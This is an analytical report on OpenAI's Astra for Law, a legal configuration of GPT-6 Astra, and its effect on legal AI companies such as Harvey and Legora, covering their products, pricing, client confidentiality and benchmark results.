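# How OpenAI's Astra for Law affects legal AI companies

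## Who builds and sells AI for lawyers

Astra for Law is a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model set up for legal work. OpenAI launched it on 17 September 2026 and offers it to law firms and the software companies that serve them. Some of those companies, above all Harvey and Legora, build their own products on OpenAI's models, so they have been competing with their supplier since the launch. How much that matters to them depends on what they add to the model, which is best seen in the market just before the launch.

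The research firm Legal Technology Hub counted 505 vendors of generative AI products for law at the end of June 2025, one of its staff said in an episode of 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *The Models Are the Product* (2025).

### The layers of the market

Frontier labs train the most capable general AI models. The labs that matter most to lawyers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their models take in and produce text on any subject, including law. The labs sell their models directly, through subscriptions to products like ChatGPT. They also sell access through an API, an interface that lets software companies use the models in their own products.

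A legal AI company is usually a customer of the second kind. It sells software made for lawyers, either to law firms or to in-house legal departments (a company's own lawyers). Harvey, from San Francisco, and Legora, from Stockholm, sell broad products that cover research, drafting and the review of large sets of documents. According to Hanson's company profile *Legora* (2026), Harvey had more than 142,000 lawyers as users in August 2026, and Legora had more than 100,000 legal professionals in July. Smaller companies focus on one type of work. Of those mentioned in Newcomer's *Harvey & Legora in a Land-Grab Race for Dominance of Legal AI*, Spellbook sells contract drafting and review, Eve serves firms that represent plaintiffs, and EvenUp concentrates on personal injury claims.

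Two long-established legal publishers, Thomson Reuters and RELX, also sell AI assistants. They own Westlaw and LexisNexis, respectively, the two databases in which American lawyers look up the law. Court decisions are public, but the publishers' hand-made annotations and citation links are not, and lawyers rely on those to find out whether a decision is still valid. Asplund, in *Glean for law*, puts the databases' yearly revenue at $2.9 billion and $1.9 billion, respectively. Thomson Reuters bought the startup Casetext for $650 million to get an AI assistant, and the *Thomson Technical Report* introduces a family of general models that the company develops itself.

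Other vendors hold the lawyers' own files. Law firms keep their work in a document management system, such as iManage or NetDocuments, which controls who may open each file. When a firm acts for clients on opposite sides, a barrier called an ethical wall keeps each client's team from seeing the other client's papers. Companies use contract management software, such as Ironclad's, to draft, approve, store and track their contracts.

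By September 2026 these businesses already overlapped. *Legal AI startup Harvey lands fresh $300 million in Sequoia-led round* (Goldman, 2025) reported that RELX's venture arm had invested in Harvey. RELX's own LexisNexis business sold a rival assistant, and Anthropic had launched a legal line in May. Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra, however, told 3 Geeks and a Law Blog that Harvey does not want to build contract management software or research databases and would rather connect to existing ones. That is a sensible division of labour, but it makes Harvey depend on other companies for a good part of what makes its answers useful.

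### One contract, from the screen to the model and back

Suppose an in-house lawyer whose employer has bought Legora receives a supplier's services agreement as a Word file. Much legal drafting still happens in Word, so Legora offers a Word add-in. The lawyer opens the agreement, picks the department's playbook and starts the review. A playbook is a written set of the department's standing negotiating rules. It gives the department's opening position on each issue, the fallbacks it will accept, and the points it will not concede.

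Ordinary software handles most of the next steps. A layer that Hanson calls the harness breaks the job into pieces, chooses a model, and assembles the text to send. That text might include a clause, the playbook rule that applies to it, some instructions, and an earlier contract from the document management system, if the lawyer has permission to see it. The text then goes to a data center where the model runs. For example, Microsoft's *Harvey makes lawyers more efficient with Azure AI infrastructure* (2024) describes Harvey using OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Harvey has since added Anthropic's and Google's models through Amazon's and Google's clouds (Harvey, 2025).

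The model returns text, such as a replacement sentence and a note that the liability cap in clause 9 is below the department's minimum. Legora's software checks the result against the original task, repeats steps if necessary, and puts the new wording into the Word file as tracked changes. The lawyer accepts or rejects each change. An audit log records what the software opened and did.

Errors multiply along a chain like this. Harvey gives the example of a system that completes 80% of the work at each of three steps and ends up with about half of it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Matching each step with the model that does it best is therefore worth a good deal of engineering.

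The money follows the same path. The lawyer's employer pays Legora for each user. A competitor's price comparison, which Hanson cites, puts this at $3,000 per user with a minimum of ten users, though a competitor is not the ideal source. Since June 2026 Legora has also charged by use for its most capable agent. Legora in turn pays for every run of the model, and its chief executive, Max Junestrand, admitted that margins in late 2025 were "okay" but "not SaaS margins", meaning they were lower than those of ordinary subscription software. If a cloud company runs the model, it charges for the computing, and the lab earns a fee for the model. Microsoft charges a subscription for Word, and the owner of the document store has a separate contract with the customer. If the lawyer worked at a law firm, a client would also pay the firm, in most cases by the hour.

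The lab therefore earns money on this contract whether Harvey or Legora has the customer. The legal AI company depends on the difference between what lawyers pay and what the model costs, so it must give lawyers a reason to pay that difference, which for a while in Harvey's case was a better model.

### Harvey, OpenAI and the custom case-law model

Two roommates started Harvey in 2022. Winston Weinberg was a first-year associate at the law firm O'Melveny & Myers, and Pereyra had done AI research at DeepMind, Google Brain and Meta. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer 100 landlord-and-tenant questions from a legal advice forum on Reddit, then showed the answers to three attorneys without mentioning AI. According to Contrary Research, the attorneys would have sent 86 of the 100 answers to a client unedited. The test was small and covered only routine law, but the founders emailed the results to OpenAI's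 general counsel and met OpenAI's leadership on 4 July 2022. By November, the OpenAI Startup Fund had led Harvey's first funding round, of $5 million, as LawNext's *Stealth Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises $5M in Round Led By OpenAI* (2022) reported.

Microsoft and other investors backed that fund, which Clark, in *OpenAI Dangles Perks and Early Access to Win Investments in AI Startups*, saw as a way to tie young companies to OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud. Harvey benefited from the tie. Pereyra recalls working with GPT-4 for about six months before ChatGPT came out (counting from the July meeting, it was nearer five), when the public had nothing better than GPT-3 and its variants. After seeing the result, the London firm Allen & Overy announced in early 2023 that it would give Harvey to its 3,500 lawyers. Pereyra argues that large firms were a good fit for a tool that made mistakes,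 because their senior lawyers already check junior lawyers' work.

Harvey still struggled with case-law research. It wanted a lawyer to be able to paste in a client's question and get a thorough answer with a source for every point. It first tried the two usual methods, fine-tuning and retrieval. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of the task. In retrieval, software searches a library and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. Neither was enough, according to OpenAI's customer story *Harvey*. Weinberg complained that retrieval can handle simple questions in areas a lawyer does not know well, but a lawyer doing case-law research is looking for material to support an argument. So Harvey and OpenAI trained a custom version of an OpenAI model, first on decisions from Delaware and then on all US case law. The added material was equivalent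 to 10 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

They announced the model in 2024. Lawyers at ten of the largest firms compared its answers with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model 97% of the time. The comparison was an easy one for the custom model, though. Weinberg said the lawyers usually chose its answers because they were longer and more complete, and the published test did not include GPT-4 with a good search tool, which is what a competitor would have built. Harvey was confident enough in the case-law models to plan its wider commercial launch around them, as LawNext's *Harvey AI to Move Out of Early Access Phase* (2024) reported that May.

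### How general models caught up

In August 2024 Harvey published BigLaw Bench, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) explains that its staff lawyers based the tasks on time entries, the lines on a bill that record what a lawyer did, and listed what a good answer to each task must contain. A response earns points for those items and loses points for faults such as invented facts, and its score is the net total divided by the points available. Harvey's own system scored 74%, which is meant to represent 74% of a lawyer-quality piece of work. The general models of that time scored around 60%, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026).

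The lead lasted less than a year. On 13 May 2025 Harvey reported that seven models, three of them from labs other than OpenAI, now outscored the system it had originally tested. Asplund describes this as general models beating Harvey's proprietary one, which is broadly right, but Harvey had run the seven models inside its own software and tuned them for it, so some of their score was due to Harvey's work. Clearer evidence came in February 2026, when Harvey reported that base models such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored 90% on its test, higher than its specialised system had scored eighteen months earlier.

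The 74% was the result for Harvey's general assistant, not its case-law model, and case-law research made up only 8.5% of the benchmark's litigation tasks. But both products faced the same problem. Pereyra later said in Sequoia Capital's *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer* that the labs' models improved so quickly that each new one soon matched whatever Harvey had gained by further training the last. The labs also sold the new model to Harvey's competitors. Harvey could not easily train on data the labs lacked, because case law is public and Harvey does not train on its customers' documents, which are confidential and often legally privileged. A Spellbook representative expressed a similar view in Artificial Lawyer's *Law Punx* (2025), saying that customers still kept asking about fine-tuned models but that fine-tuning was fairly useless much of the time.

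That may change. In August 2026 Harvey introduced a new model of its own, Tenet, as Legaltech News' *Harvey Introduces Tenet, Its First Post-Trained AI Model for Legal* (2026) reported. Tenet is based on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that others can download and train further) from the Chinese company Moonshot. In Harvey's tests on a newer and harder benchmark, Tenet fully completed about a fifth of the tasks, nine percentage points more than plain Kimi K3 and almost twice as many. Pereyra argues that open models are now good enough to make the extra training worthwhile. In early September Tenet was a research preview, and Harvey had not yet added it to its product.

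### Legora's shorter route

Legora had no model of its own. It grew out of a 2020 summer job in the Swedish courts, where a lawyer had to summarise cases and find similar ones. He tried to automate this with a physicist and two engineers, Sigge Labor and August Erséus, using BERT, an early language model from Google. It worked badly, especially in Swedish, and they paused the project. In 2023 they built a prototype on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and it worked. Junestrand, who joined them at that point, tells the story in Artificial Lawyer's *Max Junestrand, Legora* (2025). About a month after going full-time, they signed Mannheimer Swartling, the largest law firm in the Nordics, and they worked out of a conference room in its office for nine months.

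Hanson calls the first product a "GPT wrapper", the industry's derogatory term for a thin layer of software over someone else's model. Legora embraced the idea. According to Pigment's *Max Junestrand (Legora): Raising the bar in legal AI*, Legora used every frontier model while other legal AI companies were betting on fine-tuning, and it spent its effort on problems such as handling a hundred documents instead of ten. Junestrand often compares Legora's features to boats, built to rise with the tide of better models.

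He says this with hindsight, and it flatters him, but it fits what happened on BigLaw Bench. It does not explain why Harvey still leads. In the summer of 2026 Harvey had more than twice Legora's revenue, so the detour into custom models cannot have hurt it much. An early start with the big firms probably mattered more. By that summer both companies were building on models from the same labs, and Hanson finds little difference between the two products.

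### What is left to sell

The software around the model seems easy to copy for a demonstration but harder to make ready for use in a law firm. Will Chen, a former Latham & Watkins lawyer, built a free program called MikeOSS in two weeks. Goodman, writing in the Law Society Gazette in June 2026, found that it did much of what Harvey and Legora do. Michael Kennedy, who runs research and development at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, told her that people like him can easily build a Legora clone for a demonstration. In his view, the hard part is security, access control and the links to a firm's knowledge and billing systems, and few firms have the developers to build these. He would still buy Harvey or Legora, but he conceded that the labs' legal products make the purchase harder to justify.

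Junestrand points to service. Legora embeds engineers with its customers to build tools, and he says a firm like Linklaters needs an enormous amount of such help. Pereyra has a larger ambition for Harvey, which is to sell the system that runs a law firm's projects. He told Sequoia Capital's audience that the labs' products help one person work faster, while a law firm has to coordinate 20 or 30 people on a deal for six months and run a thousand such projects at once.

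Customers value this work, and a lab that has never done it would need time to learn. But labs can also write connectors and hire lawyers, and Hanson thinks these strengths will not protect Harvey or Legora permanently if the labs decide to compete for the same customers. It is an open question what a legal AI company can sell that its supplier cannot, once anyone can buy the model.

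## What OpenAI launched and who can use it

Until the spring of 2026, OpenAI was involved in legal software mostly as a supplier and early investor. In May, reports began to circulate that it was planning its own legal tools, similar to Anthropic's. Around 1 June, it hired Jason Boehmig, a co-founder of the contract management company Ironclad, to develop products for lawyers, as Above the Law's *Ironclad Founder Jason Boehmig Joins OpenAI* (2026) reported.

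Boehmig ran Ironclad, which investors had valued at $3.2 billion, until 2025. According to Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI Hires Ironclad Co-Founder Jason Boehmig as Tech Giant Moves Into Legaltech*, his new job was to lead product for the legal business, and he summed it up on LinkedIn as "Building AGI for law". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. He has also said that no single player, even a frontier lab, can do it alone. That view suits OpenAI commercially, since Harvey and Legora pay for its models and other vendors have to cooperate before ChatGPT can reach their software. It also fits what OpenAI launched, which relies on a nonprofit for its case law and on law firms for much of its testing.

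OpenAI released its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, initially to customers in a program called Daybreak, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported. An OpenAI vice president told Fortune (2026) that the model had taken the company's largest training run "by far". OpenAI launched Astra for Law two weeks later, on 17 September. By then Anthropic had been releasing tools for lawyers since January, and Google had expanded its legal offering in August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026).

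On 6 October OpenAI announced a research partnership with Ironclad, Boehmig's old company. The two are turning contracting work into tasks that OpenAI can use to train and test AI agents (OpenAI, *Advancing computer use with Ironclad*, 2026). They want an agent to operate specialised software, follow a company's business rules through many steps, and check that the result meets the original requirements. Any gains from this training would presumably end up in the general models that OpenAI sells to everyone.

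OpenAI released an updated Astra for Law on 17 November and, the same day, let every customer of ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, request access. A week later Artificial Lawyer reported that OpenAI had tried to hire key staff from an AI-native law firm (one that builds its practice around AI from the start), and that the firm had refused. According to the report, as relayed in *OpenAI Tried to Hire an AI-Native Law Firm's Team* (Faisal, 2026), other OpenAI executives made the approach, not Boehmig.

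### What the product consists of

*OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) describes Astra for Law as GPT-6 Astra with a legal search index and a set of instructions for legal analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes the additions to the model as "settings, tools, and context". OpenAI did not retrain the model, so its weights, the numbers set by training, are unchanged. Selecting Astra for Law changes the text that the model receives before a lawyer's question and the search tool it can use while it works.

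A configuration is less likely to go out of date than a custom model like Harvey's, because OpenAI can use its next model with the same index and instructions. It seems to have done that in November, when it released both the update and a new general model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) calls the update "our latest model configuration".

The legal search index covers US case law, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions, and OpenAI adds sources daily. It reaches more than 230 million URLs, but that figure is a poor guide to how complete the coverage is, because a single code of statutes can take up thousands of URLs. The case law comes from CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project.

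Everything on that list is primary law, meaning what courts, legislatures and agencies write. Lawyers who also want the publishers' annotations still need a subscription to Westlaw or LexisNexis.

The instructions, written in ordinary prose, cover legal analysis and writing. They might tell the model to separate decisions that bind the court from those that are only persuasive, or to put the conclusion at the top of a memo. Harvey's and Legora's software already sends the model similar instructions with every task, and other companies can also use CourtListener. A well-funded legal AI company could therefore put together almost everything in Astra for Law except the model. Astra for Law is new because it lets a law firm get the whole combination from the lab that makes the model.

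### One research question

Suppose a software company in San Francisco wants to hire an engineer who lives in Texas and would move to California. Her current contract bars her from working for a competitor for a year after she leaves and states that Texas law applies. The company asks its law firm whether it can safely hire her.

The firm's lawyer opens ChatGPT, picks GPT-6 Astra Law from the list of models and types in the facts. She does not have to know the right search terms. The model first has to identify the legal questions the facts raise: whether the clause is valid in California and in Texas, which state's law a court would apply, and whether the old employer could get to a Texas court first.

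The model then writes a search query, and the search software returns passages from the index. The model reads them and writes another query. A good search would find the California statute that voids most clauses of this kind and a newer one that extends the rule to contracts signed in other states. It would also find *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*, the 2008 decision in which California's Supreme Court refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions, and the Texas statute, which allows such clauses if they are reasonable in time, area and scope. Because the index is added to daily, the search could return a decision from last week, too recent to have been in the model's training data.

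Finally, the model drafts an answer with a citation for each point. Taylor (2026) reports in *OpenAI introduces law-specific AI tool, Astra for Law* that OpenAI designed the product to analyse a client's facts, develop arguments and identify strong counterarguments. Here the client's argument is that California law protects the hire, and the main counterargument is that the old employer could sue in Texas first and ask the court there to apply the contract as written. The lawyer opens each source and checks that it supports the sentence that cites it. She cannot skip this step because the model can pick the wrong case, or the wrong passage from the right case, and the firm is still responsible for the advice.

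A single search would still have the weakness that led Harvey to train a custom model. Searching with the engineer's story will mostly return cases about engineers. A model that can search, read and search again avoids much of this problem, and OpenAI is betting that this no longer requires a custom model.

### Two ways to buy it

OpenAI already sells Astra for Law directly to organisations whose lawyers will use it. It also plans to sell the product to software companies, which would build it into their own products.

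On launch day, OpenAI gave direct access only to selected law firms, through its Trusted Access program. These firms could use the product in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and running software, which is useful to firms that build their own tools. ChatGPT for Word, which competes with add-ins like Legora's, became generally available the same day.

The November change widened this route considerably. ChatGPT Enterprise customers include companies of all kinds, so in-house legal departments could now request access as well as law firms. Faisal writes that OpenAI opened the product to all Enterprise customers on 18 November, but in its own announcement on 17 November, OpenAI said only that they could request access. Sole practitioners with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription can use GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI has not offered them the legal version.

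The second route is the API. At the launch, OpenAI named Harvey and Legora among the API customers that "will be able to build on Astra for Law". The API version is called gpt-6-astra-law. Riley reported that it was due later, with no date or price. OpenAI is not known to have announced a date or a price by late November, and it is unclear whether the API version had opened by early December 2026.

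In the meantime, API customers have the general model. *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a customer story OpenAI published less than a week after the launch, describes how Harvey uses plain GPT-6 Astra to draft documents from court information, case-law research and a firm's own papers. Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was also live in the API by 19 November. So Harvey and Legora have not had to wait for better models, but in the autumn they were still waiting for OpenAI's index and instructions, which some of their own potential customers could already use in ChatGPT. This is probably a small handicap for companies that have their own search tools and instructions.

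The price of the general model gives some idea of what the API version might cost. As of 8 September, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a reference page on the model. Text that the model had recently processed cost $1 per million tokens when a customer sent it again, and jobs that could wait were half price.

If the model reads 20 court decisions of 8,000 tokens each to answer the question about the engineer, those 160,000 tokens cost $1.60. Producing 20,000 tokens, most of them intermediate reasoning that the lawyer never sees, adds $1.00. Rereading the decisions in ten further steps adds $1.60 at the reduced rate, for a total of $4.20. A lawyer who asks five such questions on each of 20 working days would cost a legal AI company $420 a month. These quantities are illustrative, but sums of that size help explain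 Legora's move towards charging by use. OpenAI could charge more for the legal version to cover the index, or less to win customers, and a company that builds on it cannot plan its own prices until it knows which.

Law firms that buy directly have no public price to go by either. OpenAI's launch post directs them to a legal sales team.

### What happens to the client's secrets

American lawyers have a professional duty to protect their clients' information. Attorney-client privilege also keeps confidential communications between lawyer and client out of evidence, but a client can lose that protection if the lawyer carelessly lets an outsider see them. The question about the engineer contains such information, including whom a client wants to hire and how worried it is about a lawsuit. Before a lawyer types that into ChatGPT, the firm has to know what OpenAI will keep and who might read it.

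OpenAI offers zero data retention on the API to eligible firms that it approves in advance, which means that it does not store their prompts and answers after handling a request. Normally it keeps API logs for 30 days to look for abuse. Zero data retention protects firms because it leaves no stored record for someone to steal or subpoena. Legal demands for stored data are a real risk. In May 2025 a federal judge in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and others against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention.

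In ChatGPT Enterprise, by contrast, OpenAI excludes these conversations from human review by default. It can still store them, and "by default" allows for exceptions, which a careful firm will want in writing. The API therefore has the stronger protection, but the firms that got Astra for Law in September mainly use it in ChatGPT.

Neither promise protects confidential information within the firm. If a firm connects ChatGPT to all its files, a question from one client's team could bring up papers that an ethical wall should keep from them. Clients also give their lawyers instructions about AI, and some do not want it used on their documents at all. In September, Latham & Watkins, one of the largest US firms, was working with OpenAI on how to handle information permissions, ethical walls and client instructions. So at launch, OpenAI was still designing the kind of access control that makes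 products like Legora's hard to copy.

### American law only

OpenAI launched Astra for Law only in the United States. Taylor, writing for Australian lawyers, reported that the company expected to add more countries soon. Giving firms in London or Sydney access would be easier than covering their law. The index that OpenAI described in September covers US law, so a lawyer with a question about English or Swedish law would get the model and the instructions but no matching library. For each new country, OpenAI would need a source of court decisions equivalent to CourtListener in the US. That gives Legora, whose first big customers were Nordic firms, some time before Astra for Law can compete fully in its home market. But Legora has been putting much of its effort into the United States, where Astra for Law is already on sale.

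## How Astra for Law performs in tests

A law firm that already pays for a specialist product has little reason to switch to Astra for Law unless the work is at least as good. OpenAI's evidence on quality comes from benchmarks, mainly one made by Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems. These benchmarks give a fair idea of how well Astra for Law answers research questions, but are much less useful to a firm choosing between it and Harvey, Legora or the publishers' assistants.

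### A research test with no partial credit

Fifteen practising attorneys, with an average of 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the 413 questions in Vals AI's Legal Research Bench. Each question took about four hours of attorney time, according to Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Legal Research Bench*. The questions cover eight areas of US law, including health and immigration. For each one, the attorneys wrote a reference answer, listed about six supporting sources and made a checklist of about nine points that any correct answer must contain. They made up the facts so that an AI model could not simply remember the answer.

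One of the five questions that Vals AI has published involves a Virginia haulage company that leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the haulage company stops paying. Under Virginia's commercial code, a business that leases equipment this way must keep paying the finance company even if the equipment breaks down. The checklist for this question has 12 items.

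The AI system has up to three hours to search the web and CourtListener, open pages and look up passages in what it has read. It then submits an answer with its sources, and GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, marks each item as a pass or a fail. The answer counts as correct only if it passes every item and every source it cites is valid. Both Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 failed the trailer question, Claude because it missed one of the twelve items despite citing eight valid authorities, and Kimi because it covered every item but cited nothing.

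A legal answer that omits one exception can be more dangerous than an obviously wrong one because it reads well, which is why the marking is so strict. Under this marking, Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 13 models in the paper, got only 42.9% of the questions fully right, although it earned 85% of the available points. Most of the missing items were not trivial, and in about 41% of failures the model missed at least one item from the group the attorneys had weighted most heavily.

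An OpenAI model grades Astra for Law's answers. Drozdov and colleagues compared this grader with three attorneys and found that it agreed with their majority on 87.4% of items, while the attorneys agreed with one another on 83.4%. It was no more lenient towards OpenAI's models than towards others. But it disagreed with the majority on about 13% of answers, so a gap of a point or two between systems means little.

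### The September result

At the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra for Law had answered 54.0% of 200 questions correctly by this standard. Riley reported that GPT-6 Astra with web search alone answered 38.7% of the same questions correctly, and that both systems ran at their highest reasoning effort. The gain is 15.3 percentage points, or 40% in relative terms (15.3 ÷ 38.7).

Some of the 15.3-point gain could be luck, because the test had only 200 questions. If the two runs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.54 × 0.46/200 + 0.387 × 0.613/200), or about 4.9 points. The 95% margin would be just under 10 points, so the true gain would probably lie between 6 and 25 points.

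This calculation overstates the margin of error, because both systems answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The proper test is a paired comparison, which counts only the questions that one system passed and the other failed, but those counts can't be worked out from OpenAI's two percentages. However, Drozdov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between different models' results on the same question, which would reduce the margin to about 7.5 points. Results from two versions of one model are probably more strongly correlated, which would narrow it further. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

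A bigger worry is that OpenAI's result comes from Vals AI's private validation set, 200 questions that Vals AI licenses to companies. Vals AI bases its leaderboard only on a separate test set of 208 questions, which it keeps to itself so that nobody can tune a product to them. There is no sign that OpenAI adjusted its instructions or search tool to suit the validation questions, but a score on the test set would be more convincing.

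In OpenAI's search tests, Astra for Law found 24% more of the reference cases on case-law questions than the plain model did. If the plain model had found 50 of every 100 cases, Astra for Law would have found 62. On a separate, audited set of questions, it retrieved "up to" 54% more of the target passages from the right court opinions. "Up to" presumably refers to the best of several results, so the usual gain would be smaller. Finding the right passage is closer to what a lawyer needs, since an opinion can run to dozens of pages and the point may depend on one paragraph.

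It makes sense that better search would help this much, because even the best models cannot do this work from memory. When Drozdov and colleagues removed the search tools, the share of fully correct answers fell by 22.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.8's share fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. This supports OpenAI's decision to add an index and leave the model unchanged.

### A middling model with good tools

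The September comparison makes Astra for Law look better by measuring it against plain GPT-6 Astra, which is not an especially good legal researcher. The 5 November leaderboard in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) ranks plain GPT-6 Astra 36th of 91 models and does not include Astra for Law. The table shows OpenAI's two figures alongside some from the leaderboard.

| System | Questions | Fully correct |
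|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law | 200, validation set | 54.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, web search only | 200, validation set | 38.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Vals AI's tools | 208, test set | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (an older OpenAI model), Vals AI's tools | 208, test set | 48.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Vals AI's tools | 208, test set | 55.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Vals AI's tools | 208, test set | 55.8% |

The two sets have the same mix of subjects and difficulty, so a rough comparison is fair. A score of 54% would put Astra for Law sixth on the leaderboard, but each score there has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so it could just as well be first or fifteenth. OpenAI's additions seem to have raised a middling model to about the level of the best general models using Vals AI's tools.

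Vals AI provides those tools for free, so Harvey and Legora can probably match Astra for Law's research score with another lab's model. Doing so need not cost much. Gemini 4 Carbon cost $8.74 per question, but Muse Spark 1.3 Max, another general model, scored 55.3% at $0.59 per question.

Access to case law cannot explain the whole gain. In Vals AI's own test, plain GPT-6 Astra could search CourtListener, but it did hardly better than in OpenAI's test, where it had only web search. The rest of the gain must come from something else, such as the statutes and regulations in OpenAI's index, a search tool that finds better passages, or the instructions. OpenAI added the index and the instructions together, so its comparison cannot separate their effects. The distinction matters to competitors because instructions are much easier to copy than a good search tool.

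GPT-6 Astra scores almost nine points below GPT-5.6 Sol on Vals AI's research questions, but it seems to be better at other kinds of legal work. In Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Niko Grupen, Harvey's head of applied research, called the model "a significant quality improvement over GPT‑5.6 Sol across complex legal tasks", praising how it drafts and handles evidence.

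Legora reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on the previous model by about 3% on average on Legora's own benchmark of legal tasks. The gain was nearly 40% on one task, checking every figure in a set of draft accounts against 41 documents. The model found all four errors that Legora had planted, including a £500,000 gap in a note on revenue. Customers are likely to comment favourably on a supplier's launch, but the 3% average is modest enough to be credible.

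### Harvey's benchmark and OpenAI's first place

Harvey published a second-generation benchmark, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) explains that each task gives the AI an instruction and a client's file, and requires a finished piece of work that a lawyer could review. This is how a partner hands work to an associate. The main difference from Vals AI's research test is that the AI works from a limited set of documents instead of searching the whole of US law.

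*Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that the benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas, with 75,000 criteria in all. To complete a task, the AI has to meet every one of its criteria, about 62 on average. If a model met each criterion 99% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would complete only a little over half of the tasks (0.99 to the power of 62). At 95% per criterion, it would complete about 4%. Real errors tend to cluster in the same tasks, so models complete more tasks than this calculation predicts, but in May frontier models still completed fewer than 10%.

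Scores have risen since May. Vals AI runs its own version of the benchmark. In its *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), dated 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.08%, and two other general models follow with 25.00% each. The two versions may differ, so the rise is only approximate.

When OpenAI updated Astra for Law on 17 November, it announced results on three benchmarks:

- On Harvey LAB-AA, a version of LAB that covers 24 areas of law, OpenAI reported first place.
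- On LAB: USCL, a test of writing briefs (the written arguments that lawyers file with a court), it called Astra for Law "a top performer". Harvey developed this test with a company called Grubel.
- On Vals AI's Legal Research Bench, it also claimed only to be a top performer.

OpenAI used "state-of-the-art" only for the first result. A top performer on the research bench may not be far ahead of other models. Twelve days earlier, the five best general models on Vals AI's leaderboard were within one point of each other. First place on LAB-AA is a stronger result, but if the scores resemble those on Vals AI's version, the top model still fails most of the tasks.

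OpenAI, which both supplies Harvey and competes with it, advertises Astra for Law using a test that carries Harvey's name. Harvey has also tested its own model, Tenet, which came second on LAB and first on a related benchmark for contracts. On the contracts benchmark, Tenet completed only two percentage points more of the tasks than the open model it is based on.

Harvey still has good reasons to publish the benchmark. Grupen and colleagues want it to improve AI agents as well as measure them, and a public test gives every lab a target. If a lab's next model is better at legal work, Harvey can buy access to it. The test also lets Harvey define what good legal work by an AI looks like, which is useful when it talks to law firms. But its rivals can also practise on the test and use it in their marketing.

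OpenAI's strong result is more believable because the test belongs to Harvey, a competitor with no motive to favour Astra for Law. However, LAB is open source, and a lab can train its models on similar tasks, so practice may explain part of a high score. First place on LAB-AA also does not show that Astra for Law is better than the product Harvey's customers use, which combines several labs' models with Harvey's own software.

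Other companies have made their own tests. Thomson Reuters (2026) describes CoCoBench, for which practising and former lawyers write the tasks. One of the lawyers, a former antitrust partner at Kirkland & Ellis, recreated a problem from his own practice. Such tests can be realistic, but the vendor chooses the tasks and criteria, so it can easily choose ones that suit its product.

### General against specialist products

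Buyers have few direct comparisons to consult, and most predate Astra for Law. In early 2025 Vals AI compared several legal AI products with lawyers on a range of tasks. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reported that Harvey came out ahead, but that the lawyers beat the AI tools at editing contracts and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. LexisNexis withdrew its assistant, Lexis+ AI, from every task except legal research, which Vals AI left for a later report.

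That report, published in October 2025, compared ChatGPT with three specialist research tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about US law. A US law firm supplied lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI, and law firms and academics graded the answers blind, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* gives the scores as 78% for Counsel Stack, 77% for Alexi, 76% for Midpage, 74% for ChatGPT and 69% for the lawyers. These scores are not comparable with those on Legal Research Bench, which has different questions and stricter marking.

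The specialists led ChatGPT by two to four points. On 200 questions, the margin of error for such a difference is roughly eight points, so the lead could easily be chance. ChatGPT tended to rely on general web pages when it should have cited the statute or the case itself. The specialist tools did worse than ChatGPT on questions that asked for a survey of a law in all 50 states. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals AI, found this surprising, because software should be able to check the states one by one without getting tired. He suspected that some of the tools had gaps in coverage or outdated data.

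Astra for Law's index addresses the weakness that ChatGPT had in 2025. If specialist tools had only a small lead then, a small research tool probably has none now, unless it has improved as much as ChatGPT has. That is bad for companies that sell little besides research.

It is harder to draw conclusions about the big companies because the comparison included none of the market leaders, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results made public. A vendor that had won would probably have wanted them published, but one refusal is weak evidence about the whole group's products.

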